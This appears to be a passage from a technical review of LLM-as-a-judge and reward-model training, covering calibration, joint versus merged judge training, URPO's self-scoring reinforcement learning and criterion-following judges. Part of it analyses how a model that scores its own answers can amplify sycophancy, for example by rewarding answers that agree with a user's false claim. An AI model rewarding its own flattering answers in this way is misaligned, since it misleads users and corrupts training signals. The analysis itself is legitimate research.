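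A judge's confidence can separate its more accurate verdicts from its less accurate ones without being calibrated. A judge that was 99.9% sure of its more accurate half and 99% sure of the rest would pass this test even if it were badly overconfident. Average entropy also covers every token in the output, including the wording of an explanation, so it doesn't estimate the chance that the verdict is right. The experiment had no matching judge trained with general data, so it can't show whether demonstrations would make the confidence more or less informative.

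### Two judging formats in one model

If narrow training makes a judge brittle, the obvious remedy is to train it on several tasks at once. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk et al., 2024) tries this by training a judge both to grade one answer from 1 to 5 and to choose between two answers. It uses 100,000 grading examples and 200,000 comparisons, built from the same 20,000 instructions. The experiment tests whether related tasks interfere when a judge learns both through the same SFT loss, but it includes no general instruction data.

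They compared joint training with weight merging, in which they trained a separate judge for each format and then combined the weights. In its simplest form, merging is a weighted average,

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{grading}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pairs}},$$

though the final models used a more elaborate variant. The table gives the average correlation with GPT-4's grades and the average accuracy on pairs.

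| Starting model | Training | Grading (correlation) | Pairs (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.417 | 64.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Grading only | 0.539 | 64.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Pairs only | – | 72.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Joint | 0.485 | 73.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Merged | 0.624 | 73.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | None | 0.541 | 74.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Grading only | 0.625 | 64.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Pairs only | – | 75.4 |
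| Mixtral 8x7B | Joint | 0.595 | 75.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Merged | 0.670 | 79.2 |

Kim and colleagues describe joint training as a case of negative transfer, which is right for grading but not really for pairs. Adding pairs lowered the grading correlation whether the judge started from Mistral or Mixtral. On pairs, the joint judge did slightly better than the pairs-only judge with Mistral and 0.1 points worse with Mixtral. The interference went one way, as it often did among the question types in Siboni and Rostami's experiments.

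Training on a single format also hurt Mixtral. After training on grading alone, it was ten points less accurate on pairs than the untrained model. If the judge graded the two answers separately, ties on a five-point scale could explain some of that loss.

Merging beat joint training on the same two datasets in every comparison of averages, so the data from the two formats was compatible and something about training on both at once did the harm. The benefit of merging came from combining the formats, not just from averaging out the quirks of two training runs. Merging pairs of Mistral judges trained on the same format with different random seeds gave 0.517 on grading and 72.2% on pairs, slightly worse than a single judge.

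Ren and colleagues found that merging SFT models usually reduced performance, but their models had learned quite different tasks. Kim and colleagues suggest that merging models trained on the two judging formats works because the formats are related but not too similar. General question answering is further from judging than the two formats are from each other, so that success doesn't show whether a developer could merge a judge with an ordinary chat model.

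### How later judges kept their other abilities

In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained RISE-Judge on a mix of judging data and general chat data, at a ratio of about four to one. They included the chat data to stop the model from losing its basic abilities, but they did not train a version without it. The 32-billion-parameter judge averaged 83.4 on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and chat, compared with 83.1 for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. The researchers credit the judge training with improving general ability.

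The comparison doesn't include a score for the model before training, so it can't support that claim. RISE-Judge started from the Qwen2.5 base model, not Qwen2.5 Instruct, which is a related model with different post-training.

The same fact changes how to read a less flattering result. On IFEval, which tests precise instructions that a program can check, Zhang and colleagues found these scores:

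| Model | Starting checkpoint | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | – | 73.2 |
| RISE-Judge 7B | Qwen2.5 7B base | 44.2 |
| CompassJudger-2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | – | 79.9 |
| RISE-Judge 32B | Qwen2.5 32B base | 62.9 |
| CompassJudger-2 32B | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 79.5 |

RISE-Judge never had the training that gave Qwen2.5 Instruct its ability to follow instructions, so the gap between them doesn't show that judge training destroyed that ability. RISE-Judge's small portion of chat data didn't replace full instruction tuning, at least for precise instructions. CompassJudger-2 began with the ability and kept it, and its general data may have helped.

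The choice of starting point made little difference to accuracy on RewardBench, so that benchmark alone gives developers little reason to add general instruction data. Yu and colleagues trained one judge by applying DPO to pairs of correct and incorrect judgments, starting from Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, and it scored 91.8%. The full recipe, which starts from the base model and uses SFT on the four-to-one mixture before DPO, produced a judge that scored 92.7%.

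Zhang and colleagues also added a sentence to the judging prompt stating that users prefer the more detailed answer when both are correct and complete. RISE-Judge 32B's accuracy on hard chat comparisons dropped by 10.67 points, while CompassJudger-2's changed less. They count the smaller change as robustness, and it probably is, since one answer in most of these pairs has a real fault and the added sentence shouldn't apply. But a judge that ignored every new instruction would be the most stable, and the judges in Huang and colleagues' study often came close to ignoring them.

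SFR-Judge's training data is broad in another way, because it covers many kinds of judging. In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned models on 680,000 pairs of better and worse outputs, with a combined DPO and SFT loss. The outputs included grades, choices between answers and yes-or-no classifications. In 70% of the pairs the judge gives reasons and a verdict, and in 15% it gives only a verdict. In the remaining 15%, the model sees the user's request and a finished judgment, and has to write the answer that received it. This last part resembles ordinary demonstrations, because the model practises writing answers to users' requests.

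The team removed parts of the recipe from the 8-billion-parameter judge and averaged the results over seven benchmarks of pairs, two of classification and four of grading:

| Version | Pairs (%) | Classification (%) | Grading (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before judge training | 71.3 | 82.4 | 0.55 |
| SFT loss only | 73.2 | 82.8 | 0.66 |
| Without verdict-only data | 76.3 | 84.3 | 0.68 |
| Without answer writing | 80.3 | 84.8 | 0.70 |
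| Full recipe | 80.9 | 85.4 | 0.68 |

Training the judge to write answers added 0.6 points on pairwise comparisons and on classification, and slightly lowered the correlation on grading. Like the general data in CompassJudger-1, it made almost no difference to judging. Verdict-only data added 4.6 points on pairwise comparisons. Wang and colleagues explain that only a few words in a long critique decide the verdict, so training on critiques alone gives a weak signal about those words. At 15% of the mixture, verdict-only data improved the judge without preventing it from grading or classifying, whereas the collapse in CompassJudger-1 happened when such data made up 83%.

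The variety also seems to make the judge easier to specialize later. Wang and colleagues trained SFR-Judge 8B on another 12,500 pairs to judge answers that must rely on supplied documents. It reached 55.6% on a benchmark of that skill, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached 45.2% after the same extra training. The specialized judge lost little accuracy on the original seven pairwise benchmarks, even at the setting that let its weights change the most.

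## One model trained both to answer and to judge

A judge that can also answer questions could score its own answers, so a developer would need one model instead of two. In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to both answer and judge. It judged slightly more accurately than a separate judge trained on preference data alone. But the best-known judging score comes from a run without the open-ended instructions, and the researchers did not measure calibration or sycophancy.

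### Two precursors from 2024

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 3,200 demonstrations, with or without 1,630 examples of judging. In each judging example, the model explains its opinion of an answer and scores it out of 5. Adding these examples raised the model's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% of pairs to 78.7%. The quality of its own answers did not change, as they won 30.5% of comparisons against the model trained on demonstrations alone and lost 30.9%.

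The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them itself, and the team trained it with DPO on the best and worst of each four. After two rounds, judging accuracy had risen to 81.7% without any new judging examples. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo went from 9.9% to 20.4%, but its answers also became more than twice as long. When the team left out the judging examples, the model's scores converged on 4 out of 5. Tied answers can't form a pair, so the first round produced only 541 training pairs instead of 3,964.

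Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, did the reverse of that experiment by adding demonstrations to judging data. Their judges answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct. The training loss was $L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda L_{\text{SFT}}$, where $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the SFT loss on the verdicts and $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the loss on the demonstrations, which are correct solutions. Compared with training only on verdicts ($\lambda = 0$), also training the judge to write solutions made it better at checking them on every task, including word puzzles and grade-school mathematics. Setting $\lambda$ to 1/4 worked well for mathematics, and much larger values made checking worse.

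This is one of the few direct comparisons of judges trained with and without demonstrations. The demonstrations were solutions to the same problems that the judge learned to check, so they are much narrower than general instruction data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better-calibrated uncertainty might explain why their judges did well on unfamiliar problems, but they tested only accuracy and best-of-N selection, not calibration. Calibration would be easy to compute, because the judge's score is the probability of "Yes".

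### How URPO trains one model in two roles

URPO uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several outputs for each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Each training batch mixes three kinds of prompt, and the model writes eight outputs for each:

1. **A reasoning problem.** The model writes eight solutions, and a program checks each one against the known answer.
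2. **A preference example.** The prompt contains a question and several answers that people or AI models have already ranked. The model writes eight evaluations, each with a score for every answer. An evaluation earns more reward the better its order matches the labels.
3. **An open instruction.** The model writes eight answers. The same model then receives all eight in one prompt, in the format of the preference examples, and writes a score for each. These scores become the rewards for the answers.

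For the first 100 steps, Lu and colleagues trained the model only on reasoning problems and preference examples, so that it could judge reasonably well before it began to score its own answers.

The 180,000 open instructions come without answers to imitate, so they are not instruction-following data in the usual sense. URPO therefore tests what happens when a judge is trained to answer through practice rather than from demonstrations.

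GRPO turns rewards into updates by comparing each output with its group. *GRPO* is sensitive to ranking errors for this reason, as *GRRM* (2026) explains in a study of machine translation. If $r_i$ is the reward for output $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Doubling every score doesn't change the advantages, so a model that scores its own answers gains nothing by giving them all higher scores.

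### A reward for order alone

The reward for an evaluation is Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. For $N$ answers with predicted scores $s_i$ and labelled ranks $g_i$, where a higher $g_i$ means a better answer,

$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sign}\bigl[(s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)\bigr].$$

Each pair in the right order counts +1, each inverted pair −1 and each tie 0, and the formula averages over the pairs. Suppose the labels rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the model scores them 8, 5 and 6. The model correctly places A above B and C but wrongly places C above B, so the reward is $(1 + 1 - 1)/3 = 1/3$. A perfect order gets 1 and a fully reversed order gets −1. *RoboReason* (2026), which trains models on robotics tasks, settled on a similar reward after trying one that gave credit only for a perfect order.

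Because only order counts, nothing in this reward teaches the model how far apart the scores should be. Yet the spacing matters as soon as the model scores its own answers. Both sets of scores below would earn the full reward of 1 on a preference example with the order A, B, C:

| Scores for A, B, C | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 2 | 0.86 | 0.54 | −1.40 |
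| 9, 3, 2 | 1.40 | −0.54 | −0.86 |

Training makes answer B more likely with the first set of scores and less likely with the second. The preference labels do not determine which set the model learns.

The reward also discourages the model from expressing doubt. Suppose the model can tell only that A has a 60% chance of being better than B. Scoring A higher every time earns an average of $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, while a tie earns 0, so the model maximises its expected reward by favouring A in every evaluation. A developer who sampled many evaluations and counted the votes would see 100% confidence in a verdict that is right 60% of the time. By contrast, the SFT loss on a verdict token is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%. URPO's reward could therefore make a judge overconfident regardless of any effect from instruction data, although Lu and colleagues didn't check whether this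 happened.

### What each kind of data contributed

Lu and colleagues started from the Qwen2.5 7B base model and varied the ratio of preference, reasoning and instruction data. The table compares these runs with a separate judge trained on preference data alone. In the separate judge's row, the last two columns describe an answering model that learned from that judge's rewards. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4o prefers the model's answers to a reference model's.

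| Preference : reasoning : instructions | RewardBench (judging) | AlpacaEval (answering) | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 57.22 | 41.61 | 24.73 |
| Separate judge | 83.55 | 42.24 | 32.66 |
| 0 : 1 : 1 | 62.39 | – | – |
| 1 : 0 : 1 | 84.70 | 43.11 | 28.58 |
| 1 : 1 : 0 | 85.15 | 31.43 | 35.03 |
| 2 : 1 : 0 | 85.31 | – | – |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | – | 44.84 | 35.66 |
| 3 : 1 : 1 | – | 42.11 | 35.77 |

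The paper's abstract cites scores of 85.15 on RewardBench and 44.84 on AlpacaEval, but they come from different models. The model that scored 85.15 on RewardBench was never trained on open instructions, and it scored ten points lower on AlpacaEval than the untrained base model. The model that scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval was trained on all three kinds of data and has no RewardBench score.

The 1:0:1 mixture is the most relevant run for a judge that also practises following instructions. It scored 84.70 on RewardBench, 1.15 points above the separate judge. Lu and colleagues treat that judge as equivalent to a 1:0:0 mixture, but they describe its training in less detail, so a difference in procedure could account for a gain this small. The result is decent evidence that practising open instructions did little harm to judging accuracy.

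The scores by category also suggest that the kind of extra data mattered little:

| Training | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate judge | 96.65 | 63.82 | 86.89 | 86.84 |
| 1 : 0 : 1 | 93.16 | 71.71 | 88.65 | 85.30 |
| 1 : 1 : 0 | 94.69 | 73.68 | 87.36 | 84.88 |

Both mixtures scored 8 to 10 points higher than the separate judge on hard chat comparisons and slightly lower on easy chat and reasoning. Lu and colleagues conclude from the 1:1:0 run that reasoning skills transfer to judging. But that run scored two points lower than the separate judge on reasoning comparisons, and replacing the reasoning problems with open instructions gave nearly the same result. The gain may come from something both runs share, such as the training procedure.

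Removing the preference data made a far bigger difference. The 0:1:1 model scored 62.39, only five points above the base model, even though its training included scoring its own answers. Self-scoring alone therefore did little to teach it to judge.

URPO's full mixture produced better answers than training with the separate judge, by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval and 3.0 on mathematics. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a score near 44% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The paper highlights a 36% relative improvement on AIME, a mathematics competition, where accuracy rose from 12.08% to 16.46%, or between two and three more problems solved out of 60. An earlier version, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), also reports that Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 43.11 on AlpacaEval and 30.34 on mathematics.

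URPO also had an advantage on AlpacaEval with other models, of 2.5 points on Qwen3 8B and 5.3 on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on reasoning data. The standard Llama 3.1 8B base model had collapsed under reinforcement learning. The mathematics gains were less consistent, at −0.2 and 1.0 points.

The team also tried starting from a Qwen checkpoint trained with SFT on the Tulu 3 demonstrations. SFT had cut its AlpacaEval score from 41.61 to 14.53. URPO raised it to 42.36, still below the 44.84 that URPO reached from the base model. Lu and colleagues suspect that SFT had narrowed the range of answers the model would try. They reported no RewardBench scores for these runs, so we don't know whether the demonstrations also affected judging.

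### Generation updates that destabilized a judge

Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, got a worse result from combining the two roles. They had the model write 64 programs for each of about 10,000 programming problems and ran the programs against tests. They then formed groups of four, each with at least one correct and one incorrect program, and used GRPO to train the model to rank the programs in each group. The reward is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that the model ranks in the right order, which is close to Kendall's tau without the ties.

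They compared this with three alternatives on Qwen3-30B-Thinking. In one, the model ranked newly written programs instead of the fixed set. In another, it trained only on writing programs. In the third, it alternated between writing and ranking every 50 steps. Judging quality in the table is measured by NDCG, which is higher when correct programs rank nearer the top.

| Training | Programs correct on first try | Judging quality | Correct after picking the best of four |
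|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 70.1 | 68.7 |
| Ranking fixed programs | 68.3 | 76.3 | 72.6 |
| Ranking new programs | 67.2 | 75.3 | 72.1 |
| Writing only | 67.1 | 74.6 | 71.4 |
| Alternating | 66.9 | 72.4 | 71.4 |

Alternating between writing and judging produced a better judge than no training did, but the worst of the four trained models, below even the one that never practised judging. Jiao and colleagues report that the updates from writing practice destabilized training. The programs to be ranked then got worse, which made the ranking practice worse and led to an early collapse.

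Several differences could explain why URPO avoided this. URPO mixes its tasks within every batch, so the model never goes 50 steps without practising one of them. The answers in its preference examples also stay fixed as the model's own writing changes. But Jiao and colleagues found that ranking newly written programs lowered judging quality by only one point, so changing candidates alone can't explain the 3.9-point gap between the best and worst runs. Alternating between tasks is a plausible cause, although Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on several tasks worked whether the tasks came one at a time or together.

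The two papers don't directly contradict each other. Jiao and colleagues compared joint training with training on ranking alone, using the same algorithm for both. Lu and colleagues compared joint training with using a separate judge, and other advantages of their procedure could hide a small loss from combining the roles. Both groups also did only one training run per setting.

Jiao and colleagues also trained the model with SFT on rankings from a larger model. This raised judging quality to 73.6 but left first-try accuracy at 65.4, whereas reinforcement learning on rankings improved both. Yuan and colleagues had also found that SFT on judging examples didn't change how well the model answered. So judging practice can improve answering under reinforcement learning, at least for programs, where the same knowledge of bugs helps with both tasks. This benefit didn't carry over to open-ended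 answers in URPO's 1:1:0 run.

### A bias shared by answering and judging

When one model both answers and judges, a single bias can affect both roles. Suppose the user from the earlier example suggests that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model writes five answers that agree and three that correct the user. It then gives the agreeing answers 8 points each and the corrections 6. GRPO converts these scores into advantages of about +0.77 and −1.29, so the model will agree more often next time.

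A frozen reward model with the same bias would have the same immediate effect, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that optimization can amplify a bias in an ordinary learned reward. Shared weights add another danger because training changes the judge too. Training the model to write agreeable answers may make it score them higher, which would widen the gap between 8 and 6 in the next round.

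In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a model rewards whichever answer it gives most often. If six of eight attempts at a sum give 12 and two give the correct 15, the six wrong answers get the full reward and the two correct ones get nothing. In such systems, reward errors built up during training and increasingly favoured wrong answers.

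To separate the causes, Tan and colleagues added controlled errors to correct rewards while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Replacing a majority vote with a judge made the rewards depend less on the model's confidence overall, but they could still depend strongly on it when the answers were wrong.

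URPO's main protection is its preference data. Throughout training, these examples reward the model for agreeing with labels it didn't produce, which Lu and colleagues intend to keep it from exploiting its own judgments. The 0:1:1 model judges poorly, which shows that the labels are necessary. The reasoning problems provide a second external check, but only on questions with verifiable answers. URPO has no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so it depends entirely on these two checks.

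The labels can correct a bias only if the labelled examples include cases where it appears. If no example contains a mistaken suggestion from a user, or if the labels themselves favour agreement, self-scoring can pass a preference for agreement on to the model's answers.

Good agreement with the labels is also weak evidence about the answers the model writes later in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) makes this point about judges in general, since a fixed test set doesn't change as the answering model does. URPO's higher AlpacaEval scores are some reassurance, because GPT-4o was the judge. But GPT-4o may share some of the model's preferences, and AlpacaEval doesn't measure how the model responds to a user's mistakes.

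Some later systems freeze the judge so that it can't drift. *EvoLM* (2026) trains an answering model together with a model that writes evaluation criteria, while the judge that applies the criteria stays fixed. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses one 8-billion-parameter model to write both the answers and the criteria, with a separate frozen judge. Freezing the judge prevents its bias from growing, but a model that writes both answers and criteria could still write criteria that favour its own mistakes.

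## Judges trained to follow written criteria

Developers can train a judge on preference pairs that each come with a written evaluation criterion. The score then depends on the criterion $c$ as well as the prompt and answer, so $r(x,y)$ becomes $r(c,x,y)$ in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Training judges to follow written criteria makes them much better at it. In most cases, a criterion seems to shift a judge's existing preferences without erasing them, though the evidence for this is indirect.

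### One pair, two correct rankings

Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg. Answer A gives the time in one sentence, and answer B discusses egg size, altitude and cooling in three paragraphs. A should win if the criterion is brevity, and B if it is thoroughness. A reward model that isn't given the criterion can at best learn how often people prefer A. If 70% of people do, a confidence of 70% in A is well calibrated, but the model will still pick the wrong answer for everyone who wanted detail.

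Now suppose that a judge leans toward the long answer by one point when it has no criterion. A criterion could add to this lean or replace it. In this invented example, the criterion is worth two points either way:

| Criterion | Gap (A minus B) if the criterion adds to the lean | Gap if it replaces the lean |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 (73% for B) | −1 (73% for B) |
| Brevity | +1 (73% for A) | +2 (88% for A) |
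| Thoroughness | −3 (95% for B) | −2 (88% for B) |

Both versions of the judge rank the pair correctly, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them here. But if the criterion were worth only half a point, the judge that keeps its original preference would still choose B under the brevity criterion. The informative tests are therefore those in which the criterion goes against what the judge would prefer without it.

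### Preference pairs with a criterion attached

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, trained a scalar reward model on 248,000 ordinary preference pairs and 69,000 pairs with written criteria. They call the 69,000 pairs "instruction-tuning" data, although these contain no demonstrations. For each of these pairs, GPT-4o wrote a criterion that favoured one of the two existing answers, and three other models checked the label. The reward model learned from these examples through the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with the criterion in the system message.

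The team trained a second model without the criterion pairs to test their effect. The benchmark has 3,725 pairs with human-written criteria and human labels, and the table shows accuracy on the pairs that aren't ties.

| What the model judges | Before training | Trained without criterion pairs | Trained with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 74.0 | 62.3 | 85.8 |
| Answers about images | 66.1 | 61.4 | 72.8 |
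| Answers about video | 71.6 | 74.2 | 79.5 |
| Answers about audio | 69.8 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| Generated images | 58.5 | 68.0 | 67.1 |
| Generated video | 61.2 | 68.9 | 72.8 |
| Generated audio | 54.8 | 66.2 | 66.4 |
| Generated 3D objects | 54.9 | 73.9 | 77.7 |
| Edited images | 48.8 | 58.9 | 65.7 |
| Average | 62.2 | 65.9 | 73.7 |

The criterion pairs helped most with text answers, adding 23.5 points. They added 16 points on answers about audio, although the training data contained no audio. On generated images they made no real difference, despite about 17,000 criterion pairs for that task. Perhaps criteria for images mostly agree with people's general preferences, so a model can do well without using them.

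The amount of data doesn't explain the gain on text. A model trained on about 74,000 text pairs, a third of them with criteria, scored 85.3% on text answers. Training on 248,000 pairs without criteria gave 62.3%, which is lower than the score before any training. Some of the drop may come from the change in format, since the untrained model wrote a critique before its verdict. But ordinary preference training also teaches one fixed standard, which is wrong whenever the criterion differs from it.

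The ablation is good evidence that a reward model needs practice with criteria to use them well. It provides no evidence about demonstrations, and Jin and colleagues measured neither calibration nor sycophancy. Sycophancy would be worth testing because the preferred answer in the criterion pairs is always the one that fits the added text, so the model might also learn to prefer answers that fit a user's opinion when the prompt includes one.

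### Criteria that were not in the training data

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge can follow criteria it has never seen. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and set aside 50 for testing. Their judge receives a principle $P$, a prompt $Q$ and a list of answers $X_1, \dots, X_k$. It writes out its reasoning and then gives each answer a score $S(P, Q, X_i)$ for how well the answer follows the principle.

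Ten language models wrote answers while trying to follow a principle, and four large models scored them. The team used the consensus score as the label and trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the resulting 4,000 or so ranked lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs. URPO's reward depended only on the order of the answers, but this reward also penalizes a wrong order more heavily when the reference scores are far apart and gives partial credit for scores close to the reference. The judge therefore learns something about how far apart the scores should be, but not how likely its ranking is to be right.

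The team built the test set, RABench, in the same way from the 50 unseen principles, and two people checked each list.

| Judge | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|
| Skywork 8B, scalar | 63.0 |
| FsfairX 8B, scalar | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-8B before judge training | 71.3 |
| RewardAnything 8B | 81.9 |
| RewardAnything, trained and tested without principles | 67.4 |
| RewardAnything, trained with SFT instead of GRPO | 62.3 |
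| GPT-4.1 | 82.5 |

RewardAnything nearly matched GPT-4.1, which had an advantage because it was one of the four models that supplied the labels. The version without principles still ranked 67.4% of pairs correctly, so general preferences are enough to rank most pairs on this benchmark. All ten language models were instructed to follow the principle, and the stronger ones probably wrote answers that followed it more closely and were also better in other ways.

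SFT on the same data made the judge nine points worse than it was before training, so the training method mattered about as much as the principles did. Yu and colleagues suggest that SFT leads to memorization.

*RewardAnything* also reports its judge's results on RM-Bench, an ordinary preference benchmark whose hard comparisons set a correct, concise answer against a wrong but detailed one. The judge scored 86.4% with a principle that put accuracy above style, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, corrected the averaging and got 83.1%. They measured only 62.6% on JudgeBench, which requires the right verdict in both orders of the answers. Despite learning to follow principles, the judge still favored the first answer, and was right 77.1% of the time when the correct answer came first and 65.1% when it came second.

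The wording of the principle also changed the results. On the hard comparisons, the judge scored 82.5% with a principle of accuracy alone and 81.6% with length added as a tiebreaker. It scored notably lower when the principle gave accuracy and length equal importance, which Yu and colleagues interpret as confusion about priorities. But the judge may have been following the principle, since a long wrong answer and a short correct one each meet half of it.

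### Criteria with a yes-or-no answer

RLBFF's judge checks one answer against one criterion. Wang and colleagues used a language model to extract criteria from people's written comments on answers. For example, a comment that some code lacked explanations becomes "includes inline comments: no". Strict filtering left 33,000 examples covering 1,414 criteria, which they used to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to answer "Yes" or "No". The reward is $\log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$.

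They also built PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs in which three annotators agreed that one answer met the criterion and the other did not. Their judge scored 91.6%, and RewardAnything, which was built to follow principles, scored 73.5%. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers as their judge, but without the criteria, scored 89.5%, only about ten pairs fewer than the judge. The criteria cover qualities that people nearly always want, such as clarity, accuracy and lack of repetition. PrincipleBench therefore barely tests whether a judge will follow a criterion that favors an answer it would otherwise score lower.

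On ordinary benchmarks the gap was wider, but much of it depended on the choice of criterion:

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Trained on "helpfulness" only | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Trained on many criteria, tested with "accuracy of information" only | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Trained on many criteria, tested with one suited to each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |

Using one criterion for everything cut the model's lead over Bradley-Terry from 7.4 points to 2.0 on JudgeBench, and from 5.1 to 3.4 on RM-Bench. Training on many criteria didn't seem to make the model worse at applying a single one. The single-criterion setup is close to a test of the model's default preferences, but the model was still given a criterion.

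### Criteria that a model writes for the judge

A judge that writes its own criteria may just restate what it already prefers. In DeepSeek's preliminary test, Liu and colleagues found that self-written criteria had little benefit, except that Gemma improved on hard chat comparisons. When GPT-4o wrote its own criteria, its accuracy on those comparisons fell from 76.1% to 75.9%. On precise instructions, accuracy fell from 56.0% to 55.6% for GPT-4o and from 56.1% to 55.8% for Gemma.

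Principles filtered using the correct labels raised GPT-4o's scores to 77.8% on hard chat and 57.5% on precise instructions. This shows that some principles help, but not that a judge can find them on its own.

Criteria from a trained generator also leave many cases unclear. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a judge uses generated principles to score answers out of 100. With one generator, preferred answers scored 18.7 points higher on average than rejected ones, but 28% of the scores for rejected answers were 80 or above.

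*C2* (2026) trains a judge to handle bad criteria by using pairs with no criterion, with a helpful one and with a misleading one. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy reached 78.5%, matching that of a judge trained without criteria but given them at test time by a model four times as large. C2 presumably teaches the judge to discount some of the text it receives, whereas RewardAnything treats every principle as binding.

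### What remains of the judge's own preferences

The most direct test would compare a judge's verdicts before and after it is trained to follow written criteria, giving it no criterion either time. No published experiment seems to do this, so the evidence comes from other comparisons.

Jin and colleagues asked general-purpose models to judge pairs first without a criterion and then with one. When the criterion conflicted with the model's first preference, accuracy was 26.3% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when the two agreed. A model that ignored criteria would be right on every agreeing pair and wrong on every conflicting one, a drop of 100 points. The models therefore mostly followed the criteria, but their original preferences still seem to have had some influence. Some of the drop could also come from the conflicting pairs being harder. Sycophancy can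 also persist despite a written rule against it.

Smaller models can be much less responsive. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the criteria for medical answers and gave them to Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. It changed its verdict for only 16.8% of answers from one language model and 32.2% of those from another. But when they kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with one that violated it, the verdict flipped correctly in only 37.7% of cases. The judge was insensitive to both kinds of change, so its failure to follow reversed criteria need not come from strong default preferences. Some of the reversed criteria, which another language model wrote, may also have been faulty.

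Judges can also react to parts of a rubric that carry no meaning. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a scale but kept the description of each level. After a correction for random variation, agreement with the original scores fell or stayed the same in all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) found that preference models sometimes ignored added context, and that fine-tuning them on pairs of responses whose correct ranking reverses when the context changes greatly improved their performance.

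In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) provide the best evidence that a default preference can be almost completely overridden. Their scalar reward model infers the standard from example pairs in its input, not from a written criterion. When they reversed the labels in the examples, the model followed the reversed standard up to 89% of the time, even when that meant preferring harmful or dishonest answers.

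The judge also seemed to have weaker built-in preferences. It scored 60.5% on RM-Bench with one example and 70.8% with 64, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same preference data scored 70.2% with no examples. The comparison is loose because the Bradley-Terry model was larger and came from a different family. Still, a model that learns to take its standard from the input may store less of that standard in its weights.

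Even a judge that follows its criteria perfectly needs another basis for choosing when they conflict. If a developer asks for both brevity and thoroughness without ranking them, the criteria don't settle whether a short answer to the egg question beats a thorough one. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave judges the exact result on each of five criteria. They told the judges to withhold a verdict if each answer was better on at least one criterion, and not to count which answer won more criteria.

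Six open models without reasoning judged every clear case correctly, but they still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases, a model chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the labels, and all of those choices followed the banned majority rule. Three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the instructions leave out. When Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol the full answers and no rule for conflicts, it picked a winner without stating its trade-off in 29.8% of 400 cases.

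### Calibration when the correct label depends on the criterion

A criterion-following judge needs to be calibrated under each criterion separately, because averages over several criteria can hide errors. The judge in the egg example that kept its lean was 73% confident under brevity and 95% confident under thoroughness. If it is right 84% of the time on similar pairs under both criteria, its average confidence matches its accuracy, but it is 11 points underconfident under brevity and 11 points overconfident under thoroughness, and scaling with a single temperature can't fix both errors.

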